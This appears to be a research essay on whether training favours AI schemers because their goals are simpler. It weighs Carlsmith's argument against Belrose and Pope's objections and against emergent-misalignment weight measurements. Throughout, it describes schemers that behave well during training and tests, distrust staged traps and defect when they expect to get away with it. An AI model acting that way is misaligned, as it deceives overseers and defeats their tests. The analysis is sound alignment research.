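Carlsmith compares the parameters saved by a schemer's simpler goal with the computation used by its extra reasoning. He supposes that a network with 1,000 layers performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps and that deciding to play along takes at least ten of them. The decision then uses about 0.1% of the computation, while the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He thinks the extra reasoning probably matters more, but comparing the two percentages requires an estimate of how much each resource affects reward. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", since a system with memory might not need to repeat the reasoning each time. Both effects could also be negligible next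 to larger influences, such as how long training lasts.

Strong selection for simplicity also implies that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce a schemer that wants hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this odd prediction. One could reply that goals which come up often in training become simpler to point to, but nothing comes up more often than the reward and what the trainers want, so the aligned system's goal would become simpler to point to as well.

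### Objections and replies

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They first object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "has a short description", and the language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely". In that case, we can't use an intuition that gold coins are a simple goal to predict what training will produce. Carlsmith calls this notion trivial simplicity and also rejects it, so the objection defeats only a version of the argument that neither side accepts.

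They also parody the argument. A network that overfits can behave very simply outside its training set, for instance by always giving the same answer, while a network that generalises has to behave in complex ways there. By the same reasoning, we should expect networks to overfit, but they mostly don't.

Carlsmith's reply to Belrose and Pope is that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function. We can check this with an addition experiment that they discuss elsewhere in the essay, in which a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. To answer those correctly and give a constant answer everywhere else, it has to know which 992 they were. Specifying them takes

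$$\log_2\binom{10^8}{992} \approx 17{,}900 \text{ bits}$$

and the network still needs their answers. A program that adds any two numbers is much shorter. The parody therefore fails if simplicity means program length. A schemer would escape this cost only if it needs no list of training situations and can work out from general knowledge whether it could get away with defecting.

Belrose and Pope's evidence about what training actually favours is more relevant. They argue that a deep network behaves like a collection of shallower ones, which would struggle to carry out the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. They also point out that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

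Carlsmith replies that a schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, so it isn't obvious that the schemer changes in the relevant sense. Both descriptions are right, because the schemer's goal stays constant while its outputs switch. A measure of the goal could therefore rate the schemer as simple, while a measure of the outputs could rate it as complex. The disagreement is about whether training responds to the complexity of the goal or of the outputs.

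Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a system stores its goal in a separate place. They think that when we talk about goals we are usually summarising patterns of behaviour, and that training whole networks for particular tasks works better than building a general engine that could serve any goal. If so, there may be no pointer to a goal whose complexity we could measure. Carlsmith answers that people clearly represent some goals explicitly, as when someone buys a flight to New York because she wants to go there. He agrees that the idea of scheming becomes much stranger if AI systems have goals only in a weaker sense.

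He also accepts that arguments from simplicity are ambiguous and weak, mainly because he thinks the extra reasoning matters more. He thinks the most productive question is whether there is direct evidence that training disfavours schemers.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a more recent form of the argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). The paper starts from the observation that several motivations, including a wish for reward and an almost arbitrary long-term goal, would all produce behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards highly. The model therefore predicts an AI system's motivations from how far a pattern of thought leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and from what training favours beforehand, which includes simplicity. Redwood Research uses "motivation" as a way of predicting the system's behaviour, and doesn't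 claim that it corresponds to a separate component inside the system.

One commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* wrote that counting possible schemers proves nothing without evidence about which networks training favours beforehand. Another asked whether slowness counts against a system in any way other than by lowering its reward. If it doesn't, extra reasoning is a disadvantage only in tasks where the system has too little time or computation.

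### Five requirements

For the goal-simplicity argument to work, someone has to show that the schemer's goal is simpler in a sense that affects training. A complexity measure must meet five requirements to show this.

The measure has to give the extra complexity of making a concept into a goal in a system that already has that concept. Both the schemer and the aligned system have to understand what the trainers want, so counting the complexity of that understanding for only one of them would create a difference that doesn't exist. In Carlsmith's figures, this mistake would raise the upper limit on the difference from 50 parameters to nearly a million.

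The measure also has to capture the kind of simplicity that training favours. Program length doesn't always do this, since parities over many bits have short programs but are hard for networks to learn. Parameter counts are more plausible but ambiguous. Scimeca and colleagues treat the size of the smallest network that learns a cue as the cue's complexity. Hubinger uses the smallest network that fits the data as an example of a preference for speed, because a larger network does more computation. A preference for small networks would therefore favour schemers if size measures simplicity, as in the first work, but count against them if it measures speed, as in the second.

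The size of the gap matters as well as its direction. To judge whether the advantage of a schemer's simpler goal outweighs the disadvantage of its extra reasoning, we need to know how much simpler the goal is and how to convert that number into the unit we use for the disadvantage.

The measure has to compare goals that fit the training data equally well, just as most of the experiments compare equally predictive cues. This requirement is harder to meet for goals than for cues. Colour and shape would be equally complex under Scimeca and colleagues' definition on the diagonal training set alone, because they produce the same labels there. They differ in complexity only because the researchers also label blue triangles and red squares. Any measure based only on a system's behaviour will likewise give a schemer and an aligned system the same score, unless it includes inputs on which they behave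 differently.

Finally, the measure has to be independent of the outcome, as a ranking of cues does. Trivial simplicity fails this requirement.

### Comparing two solutions by the size of their weights

*Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) compares two broad ways of behaving in a pretrained language model, so its measurement is more relevant to goals than a ranking of colour and shape.

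A chat model fine-tuned on bad medical advice often starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a result known as emergent misalignment. Researchers studying this result call it the general solution. To get a narrow solution, in which the model gives bad advice only about medicine, they penalized the model when its answers on other subjects moved away from the original model's. They trained each solution as a single vector added to the model's activations, as a rank-1 LoRA and as a rank-32 LoRA.

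They call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with small weights. To measure this, they scaled the trained correction $\Delta$ by a range of factors $c$ and recorded the training loss at each size $\lVert c\Delta\rVert$. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, and the narrow solution typically needed larger weights to reach its own lowest loss.

They also measured stability by adding noise at right angles to the trained correction:

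$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y, \qquad y \perp x$$

If $y$ has the same length as $x$, the new vector does too. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, it keeps 80% of the original and adds 60% of a random one. The narrow solution's loss rose faster than the general solution's. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

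The size of the weights is a plausible currency because much training penalises large weights directly. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, training minimises

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Between two solutions with the same loss $L$, it favors the one with smaller weights. The corrections also start from a model that already has the concepts of medicine and harm, so their size reflects how much is needed to use those concepts, not to learn them.

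However, the two solutions did not fit equally well. In the discussion below *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a member of the team suggests that this is because a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and an occasional mistake adds a lot of loss. Suppose the narrow model gives the right word a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases, but only 0.01 in the 5% where it misclassifies the question. Its average loss is about 0.48 bits. A general model that always gives the right word a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.32 bits, although it is less confident in most cases.

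Another participant doubted that a model would often misjudge whether a question is medical, and the team had not yet tested the explanation. If the explanation is right, a more complex rule can lose to a simpler one because it fits worse, at least until the network has learned the condition perfectly. An argument that simplicity decides between rules that fit equally well would then explain little in this case.

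The measurement is only partly independent of the outcome, because the researchers already knew that ordinary fine-tuning produces the general solution when they looked for properties that would explain it. But the loss at a given size doesn't depend on that knowledge, and it could have favored the other solution.

### How the measures compare

The table shows whether this measurement and the measures in earlier sections meet the five requirements. In the table, "equal fit" means that the measure can compare two cues that predict the label equally well, provided that researchers have data in which the cues predict different labels.

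| Measure | Pointing cost | Training's currency | Size of gap | Equal fit | Independent of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces and parity bits | No | Partly | Only within one family of cues | Yes | Yes |
| Linear decodability before training | No | Unclear | No, stops at 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest sufficient network | No | Nearly (parameters) | Coarse | Yes | Yes |
| Amplification and nesting | No | Partly | No common unit | Yes | Yes |
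| Kernel availability score | Partly | Nearly (learning speed) | Yes | Partly, also reflects predictivity | Only if computed before training |
| Pixel and token counts | No | Partly (signal strength) | Only for versions of one cue | Yes | Yes |
| MDL probing of a pretrained model | Nearly | Partly (examples needed) | Yes, in bits | Yes | Yes |
| Rule cost in a two-part code | No | Partly (examples needed) | Yes, in bits | Yes | Yes |
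| Compressed size of a written strategy | No | No, needs fitted constants | Yes, in bits | Yes | Yes |
| Loss at a given weight size, and stability | Nearly | Nearly (weight size) | Partly | No, the losses differed | Partly |

Most of the measures fail on pointing cost because researchers applied them to networks that started from random weights. A colour-sorting network with 1,200 parameters had to learn to detect colour, decide which colours go together and connect the result to its answer, and the parameter count covers all three. A pretrained system can already do the first two.

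The kernel score does better because researchers can compute it on a pretrained network, as Lim and colleagues did with the photographs of cats and dogs.

### The case that the measures are relevant

MDL probing comes closest to measuring how hard it is to point a model at a concept, because a model that already represents the subject of a sentence needs few examples to start using it. Two cues could rank differently in complexity for BERT and GPT-2, as we should expect if the measure depends on the concepts a model already has.

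Parameter counts come closest to the kind of simplicity Carlsmith favours, because a simpler goal is supposed to free up parameters. Combining the two measures would give something close to what the argument needs, which is the size of the smallest change that gives a pretrained system a particular goal. LoRA already offers a crude version. Researchers could look for the lowest rank at which a correction produces the behaviour, or compare corrections by size, as Turner, Soligo and colleagues did.

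A defender can also point out that quite different measures often predicted what networks did. Linear pieces, decodability, parameter counts and description length each predicted some choices correctly without using the choice itself. It would be surprising if a preference for simplicity that appears in image classifiers, language models and reward-trained policies did not extend to goals. Even a weak preference could matter on Hubinger's assumption that each bit halves the probability, because a gap of 7 bits would make the simpler goal 128 times as likely.

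### Goals are not cues

The main weakness of this case is that the earlier measures all capture the complexity of reading something from an input. The colour network has to detect whether a square is red, and GPT-2 had to detect a dash in the film-review experiment before choosing which tone to write in. Reading what the trainers want is about equally complex for an aligned system and a schemer, since both have to do it accurately. The argument instead concerns the complexity of caring about one thing the system already understands rather than another.

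An opponent can add that the usual explanation of simplicity bias doesn't carry over to goals. Carlsmith notes that a preference for simple functions may help networks because patterns in the real world tend to be simple, but a goal has no correct answer in the world for a simple guess to match. Training might still prefer simple goals as a side effect, but the fact that simplicity helps networks learn facts would not be evidence for this.

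A schemer also behaves like an aligned system whenever it expects a test. In every cue experiment, researchers could confirm a ranking by showing the network a blue triangle or a sentence with only one of the cues. The equivalent test for goals requires a situation where the schemer believes it can safely take power, but the schemer has good reason to distrust situations that researchers arrange. Without that test, we can calculate which goal is simpler but can't check whether the calculation predicts anything.

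Measuring weight size doesn't avoid this problem. Comparing two sets of weights requires no conflict test, but Turner, Soligo and colleagues first had to produce the narrow solution, and to do so they used questions outside medicine, where the two solutions give different answers.

The test may be possible for some systems. Hubinger suggests staging apparent opportunities to defect, and he expects this to expose some early schemers, before systems become good at recognising the traps. Those cases could give researchers a few rankings to check, but they would come only from schemers that misjudged their chances. A trap that exposes nothing is also hard to interpret, because an aligned system and a careful schemer would both decline to defect.
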